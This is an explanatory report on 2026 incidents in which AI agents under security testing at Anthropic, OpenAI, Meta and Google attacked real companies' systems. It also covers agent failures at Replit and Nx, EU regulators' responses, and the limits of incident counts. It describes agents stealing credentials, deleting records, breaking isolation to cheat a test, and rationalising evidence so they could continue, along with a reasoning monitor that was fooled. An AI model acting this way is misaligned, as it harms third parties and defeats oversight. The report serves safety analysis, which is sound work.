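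Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records, which the July report doesn't mention. Mythos 5's software was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in the first three cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

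Anthropic investigated these cases itself, at first with Irregular, the company that built the tests. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' judgement, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated, as their instructions implied. In September, it withdrew this explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

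Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic infers that the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue the task and was reckless about possible harm.

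The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion in July that newer models might respond better. Later tests give somewhat better evidence of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

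Anthropic also found that auto mode's checks would have blocked two of the three main cases. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

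### Meta, Google and a shared test company

Irregular also ran the tests in Meta's and Google's cases, which resemble Anthropic's. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Meta confirmed in August that a misconfiguration had let one of its models reach the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. These details come from Meta, which told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation.

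Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The test was supposed to be offline, but the model had internet access. Google says the model stopped once it recognised the companies were real. This account comes from Google and Irregular, as reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

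Irregular told Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini case also led to the incidents at other AI companies. Fixing one company's setup could therefore have prevented most of the cases, so they are not independent evidence of how often tests go wrong. They are better evidence of how the models behave, because systems from three developers attacked real targets when no barrier stopped them. But nobody can say how typical this was without knowing how many connected runs ended harmlessly.

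### Separating the causes

Most of the cases have more than one cause, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Case | Attacker's action | Operator's error | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None | Agent could change live data during development | Ignored instructions to change nothing |
| Amazon Q | Planted a destructive instruction | Release process included it automatically | Unknown, because the code didn't run |
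| Nx | Published malware that gave agents orders | Token theft went unnoticed until after the release | Agents could serve the malware as well as their owners |
| OpenAI | None | Isolation and monitoring failed | Broke out and attacked a real company to cheat |
| Anthropic | None | Internet left open, and no limits on targets | Discounted evidence that systems were real, or carried on regardless |
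| Meta and Google | None | Internet left open | Attacked real systems, though Gemini later stopped |

Operators can often prevent harm by restricting an agent's access, without improving the model. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the machines had been offline, and Replit's agent couldn't have deleted live data if it hadn't had access to it. Restrictions don't always work, however, and in the OpenAI case the agents found a way through one.

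The security tests are a poor guide to everyday coding because their models were told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the same misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The Replit incident, in which nobody had asked the agent to do anything destructive, is closer to what a small business might face, although Replit has since changed the 2025 product involved.

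### The regulators' response

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October 2026. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

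Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales but exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during tests. Constantin (2026) also reports this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission might instead argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. As of 6 December, it was still assessing their replies.

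### Which cases become public

A single well-documented case proves that harm can happen in a particular way and can show how bad the result may be, but it isn't enough to establish how often such harm happens, because only some failures become public.

These cases became public in different ways. Lemkin posted about his deleted database online. The Amazon Q attacker spoke to journalists, and anyone could study the Nx malware. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Google learned of its cases in late July but confirmed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had believed they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

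An agent that damages only its owner's files may never make the news. Thefts can also go unnoticed, and the two companies that Anthropic contacted had not detected the intrusions. An agent's bad decision may not get a CVE record, whereas Lovable's flaw did (CVE-2025-48757).

Publicity makes incidents appear to cluster, because the surge in reports partly reflects when companies began to look for them. Nearly all the known break-ins during tests became public between July and September 2026, but one of Anthropic's happened in January and Google's in May.

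### Why incident databases can't supply a rate

Incident databases collect cases in one place, but they depend on what journalists and security companies choose to publish. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the Replit case as incident 1152 and reproduces Snyk's article on Nx. Searching technical databases doesn't solve this problem. The summary in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), a public malware record, describes credential theft without mentioning coding agents.

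The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for Meta's case, both with AI-generated summaries. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to another company's systems and classes them as harm to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include the same event twice, with two different levels of severity.

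The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Better logs would make the count more complete, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times an agent could have caused such an incident.

Anthropic's searches are unusual in providing totals that could be used to calculate a rate of harmful runs. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The wider search found seven in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts of work unrelated to hacking. To judge the models' behaviour, it would be more useful to know how often they attacked a real system in hacking tests with an open internet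 connection.
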